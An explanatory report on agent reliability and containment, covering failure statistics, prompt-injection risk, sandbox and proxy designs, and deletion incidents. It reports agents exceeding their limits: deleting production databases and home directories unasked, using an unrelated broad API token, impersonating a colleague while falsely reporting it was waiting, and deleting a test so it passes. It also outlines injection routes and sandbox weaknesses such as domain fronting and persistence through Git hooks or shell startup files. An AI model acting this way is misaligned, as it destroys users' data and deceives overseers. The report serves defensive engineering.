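# Making deployed AI agents dependable: sandboxing, human fallback and scoped integration

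## What makes an AI agent undependable, and what can be changed around the model?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions. Most agents today combine a large language model, which produces text, with ordinary software that turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command, querying a database, sending an email or moving a machine. Businesses use agents for tasks such as writing code, answering customers and preparing insurance approvals. Some agents get stuck halfway, some finish the wrong task, and a few do real damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites one such case at the start, in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this.

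A developer who wants a more dependable agent can train a better model or keep the same model and change its surroundings. Three ways to change the surroundings are sandboxing, which limits where the agent can act; human fallback, which has a person take over when the agent cannot proceed safely; and scoped integration, which connects the agent to particular applications through a small set of defined actions.

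### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model gives it a text containing the task, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model reads the text and writes a tool call, which is a request for outside software to do something, such as run a test or send a message. The surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes the next call. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or a limit on steps, time or money ends the run.

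*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, divides an agent system into the model, the harness (the software that assembles the text, executes the calls and applies the limits), the environment where the actions take effect, and the person or institution that delegates the task. Success rates measure the whole system. The review cites SWE-agent, a coding agent whose designers showed that changing the commands and feedback can change performance while the model stays the same.

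*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that involved both the model and its surroundings. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The model made a strange choice, but its surroundings allowed it. The task did not require the power to rename accounts, and nothing stopped the run for a check.

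### Capability and dependability

Benchmarks usually report the share of tasks that an agent completes, which measures average capability. Dependability is a stronger property. Wang and colleagues define it as service that people can justifiably trust under stated conditions, a definition borrowed from older work on computer engineering. An agent that averages 60% might solve the same 60 of 100 tasks every time, or it might have a 60% chance of solving each one. An owner can keep the first kind of agent away from the 40 tasks it fails, but cannot confidently give the second kind any task.

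The gap shows when researchers repeat their tests. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) comes from Postman, a company that makes tools for APIs (interfaces through which programs call an application's functions directly). It ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks. The models scored between 85% and 92% when at least one success in five attempts counted as solving a task, but between 42% and 86% when all five had to succeed. The stricter count is the relevant one for an agent that pays invoices, because a wrong payment goes out before anyone can try again.

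Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, asked whether dependability, which they call reliability, has kept pace with capability. They split it into four dimensions:

- consistency: whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task;
- robustness: whether it copes with technical faults and reworded instructions;
- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its results;
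- safety: how often it breaks the rules of the task, and how badly.

They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, and on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk. They ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions, injected faults such as failed API calls, and altered data formats. One of their measures, outcome consistency, gives each task a score of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, 0 for an even split, and 0.36 for four successes in five.

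They found that over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has the newest figures, calculated with a corrected consistency formula. Across its 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

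The overall score probably understates the progress a little. It averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and every agent scores between 0.84 and 0.99 on robustness, which leaves little room for improvement. Predictability varies far more, from 0.43 to 0.84. Consistency is better evidence for the Princeton view, because an agent with 28% accuracy scored 0.76 on it and an agent with 80% accuracy scored 0.77. The average excludes safety. Recent models break fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation.

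In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier draft of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain how they could be wrong. The pattern of the remaining failures may stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, which they put at 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised, high-stakes work. They doubt that agents are on track to reach that level. They also acknowledge that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they reject this projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. They cannot tell from their data which projection is right, and they have no results for models released since mid-2026.

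### How errors compound

Long tasks magnify small failure rates. Suppose that each step fails with probability *f*, that steps fail independently of one another, and that one failed step ruins the task. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At 99% success per step, 50 steps give

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605,

so about 60% of tasks come out right. Now suppose that a test, a second program or a person catches and repairs 80% of the failed steps. Only a fifth of the failures still count, the effective failure rate per step drops from 1% to 0.2%, and the result is

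(1 − 0.01 × 0.2)⁵⁰ = 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.905.

The share of failed tasks has dropped from 40% to under 10% without any improvement in the model. Shortening the task has the same effect. With 99% success per step and no repair, an agent completes a ten-step task 90% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the longest task that an agent completes with a given probability *s*. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, that length is ln *s* / ln *p* steps. For a 50% chance of completing the task, it is about 69 steps at 99% success per step and 346 at 99.8%.

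Steps in real tasks are not independent, so an agent's success rate on a chain of them can be higher or lower than independence predicts. In the Postman benchmark, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of subtasks when given them one at a time. If the subtasks were independent, it would pass about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because the grader does not recheck every intermediate step of a chain. The rest is probably because a model that copes with the early part of a given simulated system tends to cope with the later part too. Failures therefore bunch together. Wan and colleagues excluded the groups of tasks that contained most of the chains no model could pass. In 77% of the remaining failed 20-subtask runs, the agent brought the system to the correct final state but then gave a wrong or incomplete answer. Nearly all of those runs came from two of the simulated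 systems.

Other experiments show that a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum, with one number to look up per turn. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns fell further. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this effect, but they still do worse on longer tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models the same opening steps, once as a whole task and once as the start of a task twice as long. In all four experiments, average accuracy on the shared steps was lower in the longer version, and the extra material in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop.

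Curves of success against task length cannot show whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that this risk is constant for each minute the task would take a human. An agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and could complete tasks about a third as long 80% of the time. Ord has since concluded that the risk declines during a task. Zhao objects that tasks differ in difficulty. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve as a risk that declines within every task. Independent compounding is best treated as what *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

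The 80% repair rate is a bolder assumption than independence. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the error completely. Usually the agents made a new plan based on the same false belief. Restarting from a saved state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, and the agents would have repeated it.

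Claude, a language model, did the annotation for that study, and no human has checked a sample of it. A bigger limitation is that a collection of failed runs leaves out every run in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed, so nobody can derive a repair rate from these figures. They are better evidence about the kind of error that goes uncorrected. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from errors that the environment reported, though one model ran into 468 rejections along the way. They were much worse at retaining details when no error message prompted them. A repair rate of 80% is plausible for failures that the environment reports, but reaching it for unreported failures would require a check from outside the agent.

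### Prompt injection

All of the failures above are accidents, but people can also cause failures deliberately through prompt injection. They place instructions for the agent to follow in material it will read, such as a web page or an email. The Record reports an example from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in which a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the screening system to ignore its other instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

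The weakness arises because the agent's loop gives the model the user's instructions and the contents of the web page as one stream of text, and the model has no built-in boundary between them. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* compares this to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate powers on the outsider's behalf. Developers can train a model to favour its user's instructions, or mark the untrusted text as data, but the model has still only learned the boundary and may get it wrong.

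How often an attack works depends heavily on the environment the agent runs in. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the same model operated software through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the breach rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

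Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. No attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. But 2% is still a lot for an agent that reads strangers' email all day and can make payments, and attackers can keep trying. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC advises reducing both the risk and the impact of an attack, and not using language models at all in systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

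### What developers do in practice

Many teams with working agents limit them to short, supervised runs. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) reports a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 interview-based case studies. Its main results concern the 86 respondents whose systems were in production or in a pilot phase. Of the 60 who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so inside a sandbox.

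Reliability was the developers' main difficulty, and in interviews they described how they shipped products anyway. Some agents can read production systems but not change them. Others work in a sandbox, and their changes must pass rule-based checks before reaching the live system. One team put a simplified interface between the agent and the systems behind it, and another gave the agent the same permissions as its user. Agents that deal with outside customers often need a person's approval at critical steps.

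The participants came largely from the research team's own networks and events, and the version of the paper presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026 still uses data from April to November 2025. The paper advises against treating the percentages as fixed. Some agents already run for much longer. Anthropic found that the longest sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that people were giving the models freedom they could already have used.

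### Expected loss and the three methods

A simple product separates the different things that these precautions do:

**expected loss = failure rate × share of failures not caught × loss per uncaught failure**

Rabanser and colleagues score safety similarly, as the probability of a violation times its average severity. The product above adds a term for the failures that somebody catches in time. Suppose an agent fails on 5% of its tasks, a reviewer misses half of the failures, and each missed failure costs $200. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.5 × $200 = $5 per task. Halving any of the three numbers reduces the loss to $2.50, so a developer who cannot make the model fail less often can gain as much by improving review or reducing the cost of each missed failure.

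The formula leaves out the time people spend on precautions and the useful work that a restricted agent can no longer do. It also produces an average, which can obscure a rare disaster. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score for that reason. The three numbers are also not independent, since a failure that nobody notices may do damage for longer.

Sandboxing means running the agent in an execution environment whose limits on files, network and resources are set outside the agent, so they do not depend on the model's judgment. It is often combined with rollback, which returns a system to a saved earlier state. Both mainly reduce the loss per uncaught failure. A sandbox shrinks the agent's reach, meaning everything it could change or disclose with its access, and rollback undoes some of the damage afterwards.

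Human fallback means that a person advises, decides or takes over when the agent cannot proceed safely. The person may be a remote operator who helps a robotaxi past an obstacle, or an employee who receives the cases a customer-service agent passes on. Its main effect is to reduce the share of failures that nobody catches, but only if the right cases reach the person in time.

Scoped integration means connecting an agent to particular applications through a limited set of defined actions, instead of giving it general use of a computer. A refund agent might have three actions: look up an order, check the refund policy, and issue a refund up to a fixed limit. With fewer and clearer choices, the agent should fail less often. Each failure should also do less damage, because an agent with only those three actions cannot delete the order database.

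## How does a sandbox contain an agent?

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits, so they hold even if an agent misreads its task, follows an injected instruction or runs a script that does more than its name suggests. For example, the coding agent Claude Code has an optional sandbox for the shell commands it uses to run tests, install software and manage files.

### One command, step by step

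Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to check that a project still works, and the model answers with a tool call containing the command `npm test`, which starts the project's tests. At this point the command is only text. Anthropic's documentation describes what happens next when the sandbox is on:

1. Claude Code compares the text of the command with the user's permission rules, which can forbid it, allow it or require an approval prompt. In "auto-allow" mode, most commands that will run inside the sandbox need no prompt.
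2. Claude Code starts the command inside the sandbox. On Linux it uses a tool called bubblewrap, which gives the command its own view of the computer's files and a separate network space with no outside connection. On a Mac it uses Seatbelt, a restriction system built into macOS.
3. The command runs. To open a file or a network connection, it has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, through a system call. The kernel refuses any request that breaks the limits, and the command receives an error such as "Operation not permitted".
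4. The command starts other programs, and the same limits apply to them.
5. Claude Code adds the output to the text that the model reads next, including the name of any network host that the sandbox blocked.

The fourth step works because of how operating systems create processes (running programs). On Linux, a new process begins as a copy of the one that started it. It stays in the same file and network spaces and keeps the same filters, which it can tighten but not remove. A Seatbelt profile likewise covers every process that the first one starts. The command `npm test`, for example, runs whatever script the project's developers have put under that name. The command's text looks harmless and doesn't show what the script does, but the kernel checks each file that the script tries to open.

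Some legitimate commands fail in the sandbox. Docker, a tool for running software in containers, does not work inside it at all. The model can then request to rerun the command outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, Claude Code refers the request to the user or a second model, refuses it, or runs the command immediately. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, identifies this as a weakness. A process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the limits, so a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can cause a command to run without them. Administrators can turn off the option to rerun commands outside the sandbox.

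An agent also has to recognise why a command failed. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, describes how the sandbox for the coding tool Cursor was built. In early tests, the agent often repeated a blocked command unchanged. The developers rewrote the error messages to name the restriction responsible and sometimes to suggest asking for more access. Agents then recovered much better, and their benchmark results improved.

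Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as do local MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to other applications. Blocking sandboxed commands from reading a password file does not block the file-reading tool, which follows separate permission rules. To put everything behind one boundary, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's standalone sandbox program. Anthropic considers the built-in sandbox not enough by itself for fully unattended work.

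### Why files and the network both need limits

By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can write only to the project's directory, a temporary directory and any others the user adds. It can read nearly everything on the computer, including files containing passwords, unless the user blocks them. The network allowlist starts empty.

A few files inside the project stay read-only because other programs later act on them. One example is a Git hook, a script that the version-control program Git runs automatically, such as when a developer saves a new version of the code. If a sandboxed command could write a hook, Git would run it at the developer's next save, outside the sandbox and with the developer's full access. The sandbox also protects Claude Code's own settings, which a command could otherwise change to give itself more permissions.

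Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the 2025 post that introduced the sandbox, argues that limits on files and limits on the network each fail without the other. If the sandbox limits only files, an injected instruction can make the agent read the developer's SSH key, which gives access to remote servers, and send it to an attacker. A limit on writing files does not prevent this, because the agent only needs to read the key and connect to the network.

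Now suppose the sandbox limits only the network. The agent cannot send the key directly, but it can add a line to the file of commands that the computer runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. The next time that happens, the line runs outside the sandbox and sends the key.

This argument is convincing for attacks but weaker for accidents. An agent can delete the wrong directory without a network connection, so file limits alone prevent a lot of accidental damage. Blocking reads as well as writes makes an open network less dangerous, since an agent cannot send a key it cannot read. It can still send the project's source code, which it has to read to do its work.

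### The proxy that controls the network

A sandboxed command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests. Claude Code gives each command the proxy's address through environment variables, which are settings that a program passes to the programs it starts. To download a package, npm sends the proxy the name of the host that stores it. The proxy checks the name against the network allowlist, then connects, refuses or waits for the user to decide.

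The proxy also checks which address a domain name resolves to. Someone who controls a domain can point it at the user's own machine, or at the internal address from which a cloud server gets its credentials. Claude Code's proxy refuses a name that resolves only to such addresses, even if the name is on the allowlist. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, makes a similar check, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that an attacker may still get around it by changing the address afterwards.

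By default, Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it relies on the host name that the command supplies. If the same hosting service handles two hosts, a command can sometimes give the proxy the name of the approved one and then request the other inside the encrypted traffic. This is known as domain fronting. An organisation concerned about it can install its own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic.

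Even when the host name is genuine, an allowlist entry gives the agent every function available at that address. An entry for github.com, for example, lets a command upload files as well as download code. Anthropic's engineers used to think of the allowlist as a list of destinations, but for this reason they now think of each entry as a "capability grant".

The proxy also breaks some legitimate software. Most database drivers ignore the proxy environment variables and try to connect directly, so they fail even when the host is on the allowlist. The usual remedy is to run the affected commands outside the sandbox, which also removes their file limits.

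### Keeping credentials outside

An agent cannot leak a password or other credential it never had, but it may need one to do tasks such as uploading code to GitHub, where many developers store their projects. Claude Code on the web, which runs each session on Anthropic's servers, handles this with a separate proxy for Git. In the original design, Git inside the sandbox held a temporary credential that worked only with the proxy. For each upload, the proxy verified that credential and checked the request, including whether it went to the permitted branch (a separate line of versions within a project). It then attached the real GitHub credential and forwarded the request.

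The current documentation describes a different design. The virtual machine still holds only a short-lived credential for its session, and the proxy adds the real one. The proxy now rejects attempts to delete a branch or upload anything other than a branch, while GitHub decides which branches the session may change by applying the project's protection rules to the access the user has connected. A project without such rules therefore has less protection than the original design suggests, and a rule that the user's account can bypass will not stop the agent.

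The same idea works on a developer's own computer. Claude Code can replace a credential inside the sandbox with a meaningless placeholder. When a command sends a request containing the placeholder to an approved host, the proxy decrypts the request so it can substitute the real value. Some requests, such as those to Amazon's cloud service, also need a signature calculated from their contents and the secret key, so the proxy has to recalculate the signature with the real key.

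*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a sandbox built on small virtual machines. Its proxy inserts the real credential only for exact host names and only in one header (a labelled field at the start of a request). It blocks the credential anywhere else in the traffic it can read. It also removes the credential from replies, because a website might otherwise send it back to the agent.

Codex's cloud version takes a simpler approach. A set-up phase can use the network and the user's secrets to install software. Codex then removes the secrets before starting the agent, which works offline by default. This suits an agent that only edits and tests code, but one that must log in to a service during its task still needs something like a proxy.

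All of these designs protect the credential better than they protect the account behind it. An agent that can upload code through the proxy can also upload bad code, although an attacker cannot steal the credential and use it later.

### Four kinds of boundary

Developers can sandbox an agent in several ways, which differ mainly in how much the agent's programs share with the host (the computer they run on) and how much overhead the separation adds.

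**Operating-system restrictions** run the agent's commands as ordinary processes on the host and limit what the kernel lets them do. On Linux, developers combine several tools. Bubblewrap creates separate file and network spaces, Landlock restricts access to files, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. These restrictions take effect almost instantly, and the agent can use the tools already on the machine. But the agent's programs all share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw may let one escape.

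Cursor's developers chose Seatbelt to sandbox agents on the Mac after considering three other options. Containers would have limited users to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Apple's App Sandbox, designed for the Mac App Store, would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, including programs the agent had just written. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, but major applications such as Chrome still rely on it.

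On Linux, Cursor combines seccomp with Landlock. Users can list files that the agent must not read, but seccomp cannot easily identify which file a system call refers to. Cursor therefore finds the listed files in advance and covers them with unreadable copies, which is the slowest part of setting up the sandbox.

**Containers** package a program with its own set of files but share the host's kernel. Running many at once takes few computing resources. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) gave models containers for working on general tasks. Each container used about 50 MB of memory when idle and 200 MB at its peak, so 512 of them took about 5% of one large server's memory. Executing the models' commands took about 2% of the total running time.

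**gVisor** puts a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between a container and the host. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles them itself, so the agent's programs have far less direct contact with the host's kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports how much this slowed a healthcare deployment. Opening a network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, which is negligible compared with the 0.5 to 3 seconds the model took to respond. Reading files in sequence took about 20 to 40% longer. This mattered little because the agents rarely had to wait for files, but it would matter more for a coding agent that compiles a large project.

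**MicroVMs** are small virtual machines, each with its own kernel on simulated hardware. To reach the host, an attacker has to break through both that kernel and the virtual machine. Firecracker, which several agent sandboxes use, simulates minimal hardware and starts in a few hundred milliseconds or less. That is fast enough to give every job its own machine, but starting a new one for every command would add a noticeable delay.

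The separation also makes some ordinary work harder. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on the Mac, using 23 tests of things a developer might need them to do. Two passed 19 and the other three passed 12. SideKernel was one of the two leaders, but its developers also wrote the benchmark, and the products have different purposes. The scores are therefore better evidence of how much can go wrong inside a microVM than of which product is best.

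| Boundary | Shared with the host | Start-up | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Kernel and installed tools | Almost instant | Weaker separation; some tools fail |
| Container | Kernel | Usually under a second | Needs its own copy of the tools |
| gVisor | Little direct contact with the kernel | Similar to a container | Slower file access; Linux only |
| MicroVM | Physical hardware | Up to a few hundred milliseconds | More memory; harder to use local tools |

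Engineers are reducing the time and memory that stronger separation requires. *TideSand* (2026) reviews several systems for running sandboxes in bulk. SpecBox uses the model's unfinished output to predict that the agent will soon need a sandbox, and starts preparing one early. AgentZip compresses a sandbox's memory while the model is producing text. Both make use of the large share of time an agent spends waiting for the model.

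Anthropic uses different boundaries for different customers. In the chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code uses operating-system restrictions, partly because developers can usually judge whether a shell command is safe. Users of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, often can't judge this, so Anthropic gave it a full virtual machine.

Anthropic first ran the whole Cowork agent inside the virtual machine, so when the machine failed to start, Cowork could not explain what was wrong. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside and left only code execution inside. Corporate security teams also found that their software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine in real time, although they can collect its logs afterwards.

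In Anthropic's experience, the established mechanisms (virtual machines, gVisor and seccomp) have held up, while its own allowlist proxy has failed. Developers should therefore take at least as much care with the allowlist and the proxy as with choosing the strongest isolation mechanism. A microVM makes sense when an agent runs untrusted code unattended or when several customers share a server. For a developer who works alongside the agent and needs local tools, operating-system restrictions are usually the better choice.

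### What coding agents do by default

Many people never change a product's settings, so their protection depends on the defaults. The table compares four coding agents running on a user's computer, based on documentation from June to November 2026. For Claude Code and Gemini CLI (Google's command-line coding agent), the last two columns apply once the user turns on the sandbox.

| Agent | Sandbox on by default | Where commands can write | Network access |
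|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Project and temporary directories | Only hosts that someone has approved |
| OpenAI Codex | Yes | Project and temporary directories | None |
| Cursor | Yes, for commands that can run in it | Project and temporary directories | A built-in list of common developer sites |
| Gemini CLI on a Mac | No | Project directory | Open |

Codex has the strictest defaults. An agent must ask before installing a package, and it cannot alter the project's Git data. Cursor avoids many of those interruptions. Cursor's *Run Modes* explains that the recommended setting runs commands in the sandbox when possible and sends most others to a small model, which approves or blocks them. The built-in allowlist includes package download sites, github.com, google.com and several public file-hosting services.

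This convenience leaves a security gap. According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, sandboxed commands can by default read the directory where developers usually keep their SSH keys. They can also contact github.com, which Anthropic warns could be used to send out stolen data. Since October 2026, Cursor users have been able to choose a stricter mode that asks before the agent reads anything outside the project. Codex users can make particular secret files unreadable.

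Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes a default Mac profile that restricts writing but allows broad reading and open network access. Under the two-boundary argument, this is only half a sandbox. It protects the rest of the computer from a careless deletion, but would not stop an agent from following an injected instruction to steal a key. Users can select stricter profiles or gVisor. The documentation also explains how to turn off a separate sandbox around individual tools, so some users may have more protection than the table suggests.

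Google has since moved most individual users from Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI. It announced that Gemini CLI would stop serving them on 18 June 2026, while customers with business licences or paid API keys could keep it. The settings screen in Google's tutorial *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* shows the sandbox switched off, though access to files outside the project is also off.

A sandbox may not be running even when it is turned on in the settings. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, perhaps because a required program is missing, the agent runs its commands without one unless the user has set it to stop instead. Companies can enforce stricter rules centrally. OpenAI, for example, requires its staff to run Codex in a sandbox, allows connections to expected sites and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

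Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, complains that the makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust a sandbox.

### Fewer interruptions

Companies often promote sandboxes by citing how much they reduce interruptions. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut approval prompts by 84% in its internal use. Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies counted different things among different users, so the figures do not show that Anthropic's sandbox works better.

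Both figures measure convenience, not harm avoided. Claude Code's auto-allow mode skips the prompt because a command is inside the sandbox, so a sandbox with very loose limits would remove at least as many prompts. To measure safety, a company would have to compare the damage done by similar agents on similar tasks with and without a sandbox. Fewer prompts may still improve safety if people pay more attention to the ones that remain.

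### Isolation between an agent's applications

A sandbox around a process does not separate the texts that the model reads. Suppose a user connects an agent to two taxi services, and the description of one contains a hidden instruction to overstate the other's prices. Even if each service runs in a perfect sandbox, the model reads both descriptions together and may follow the instruction.

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2025) gives each application its own model instance and memory. A central hub passes each user request to the right application. Applications cannot read each other's text or call each other directly. To cooperate, they must exchange messages in a fixed format through the hub, with the user's permission. In the researchers' tests, the design blocked many attacks that worked on a shared system, without losing functionality. It added less than 30% to the running time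 for three-quarters of the queries.

That trade-off is reasonable for an agent that handles private data from several companies. But an application can still mislead the model instance assigned to it, and the permission requests bring back some of the interruptions that sandboxes are supposed to remove. Anthropic describes a related risk with sub-agents, agents that work for another agent. A sub-agent can read an untrusted page and return only a few structured facts. If the main agent trusts those facts more than it would trust the page, an attacker who deceives the sub-agent can also influence the main agent.

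### Sandboxing a browser

A network allowlist can be too coarse for an agent that uses a web browser, because the user has often already logged in to email, shops and a bank. The allowlist can only permit or block each site as a whole, so it cannot let the agent read a bank balance while preventing a transfer.

*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) is a browser extension that limits the individual requests the browser sends to websites. The agent works with clicks and keystrokes, which are a poor basis for rules because a button can move and the same click can mean different things on different pages. But to place an order or delete a message, the browser has to send the website a request, however the agent presses the button. ceLLMate uses a map of each site to translate these requests into meaningful actions, then permits or blocks them according to a policy.

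Websites supply basic rules, and a language model adapts them to the user's task, so an agent asked to compare prices need not be given permission to buy. The researchers report that the extension stopped several types of prompt injection with negligible delay. Somebody has to write the map for each site and update it when the site changes, which will be easier for a few large shops than for the whole web. The language model can also choose a policy that is too permissive, and the extension will then let through any harmful request the policy allows.

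## What damage does a sandbox not prevent, and can it be undone?

A sandbox limits what an agent can do, but it doesn't check whether a permitted action is right. Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a failing test pass, and the agent deletes the test. The sandbox allows this because the agent has permission to delete files in the project directory. Tighter limits would not help, because the agent has to change files in that directory to do its work.

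Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers on the security of the software around agents. One of them measured how often agents take well-meant actions outside their task, and found rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. None of the survey's papers on access control deals with this problem. Many such actions are probably harmless, but some of them destroy data. The damage can come about in four ways:

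- **No sandbox.** The agent runs with all of its user's access, so a mistaken command can reach anything the user can.
- **Too much inside the sandbox.** The limits hold, but valuable files lie within them.
- **A valid credential for a live system.** The agent sends a request that a remote service accepts, and the damage happens on that service's computers.
- **A flaw in the boundary.** Faults in the software that enforces the limits can let an agent's programs past them, and Rashidi confirmed four security flaws in container software and coding tools, all since patched.

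### Deleted files

Docker's *Coding agent horror stories* describes a case with no sandbox. A developer gave Claude Code a routine clean-up job, and it ran this command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three items are project directories. The last is shorthand for the user's whole home directory, and `rm -rf` deletes everything it is given without asking for confirmation. The developer lost documents, family photos and years of project files. The command also deleted the computer's stored passwords, so Claude Code could no longer log in to its own service. Docker sells sandboxes and so has a reason to tell such stories, but a sandbox that limited writing to the project would have reduced the damage. The kernel would have let the command delete the three project directories and blocked the other deletions.

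*Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* (Tom's Hardware, August 2026) reports a similar case, in which the agent mistook the home directory for a temporary backup.

A test area can contain links to live files, as a September 2026 case shows. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) (Ukrainian for "I broke something"), a developer told Claude Code to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. Ten repair jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild a test copy called the "mirror", which contained 614 Windows junctions (folders that point to another place on the disk) linked to the developer's live files. While clearing out the mirror, the agent followed these links and deleted about 55,550 files, of which about 7,300 were meant to be deleted and 48,218 were live.

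The developer's local Git repository was damaged too. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the saved contents and history behind them were gone. The whole account rests on one person's Reddit post, since deleted, and on TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The TechRadar article gives the duration as 103 seconds and describes the deletion as alleged.

If the deletion happened as described, a full copy without pointers would have prevented it. A rule that allowed writing only inside the mirror would also have prevented it, if the rule applied to each file's real location rather than the path the agent used. A copy of the repository on another computer would have limited the loss to work done since the last upload, though it would not have stopped the deletion.

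### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion of its production database, the live one its customers depend on, to 24 April 2026. Both sides have published their own account. PocketOS's founder wrote first, before anyone had recovered the data: Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The hosting company, Railway, replied through one of its staff: Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together they give this sequence:

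1. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, an environment for trying out changes. It ran into a credential that did not match.
2. The agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token, a credential that programs use, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the account.
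4. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. The token was valid, so Railway's system carried out the request at once and did not ask for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production data. Its backups seemed to have gone with it, and PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old.
6. Railway later recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both companies confirm this.

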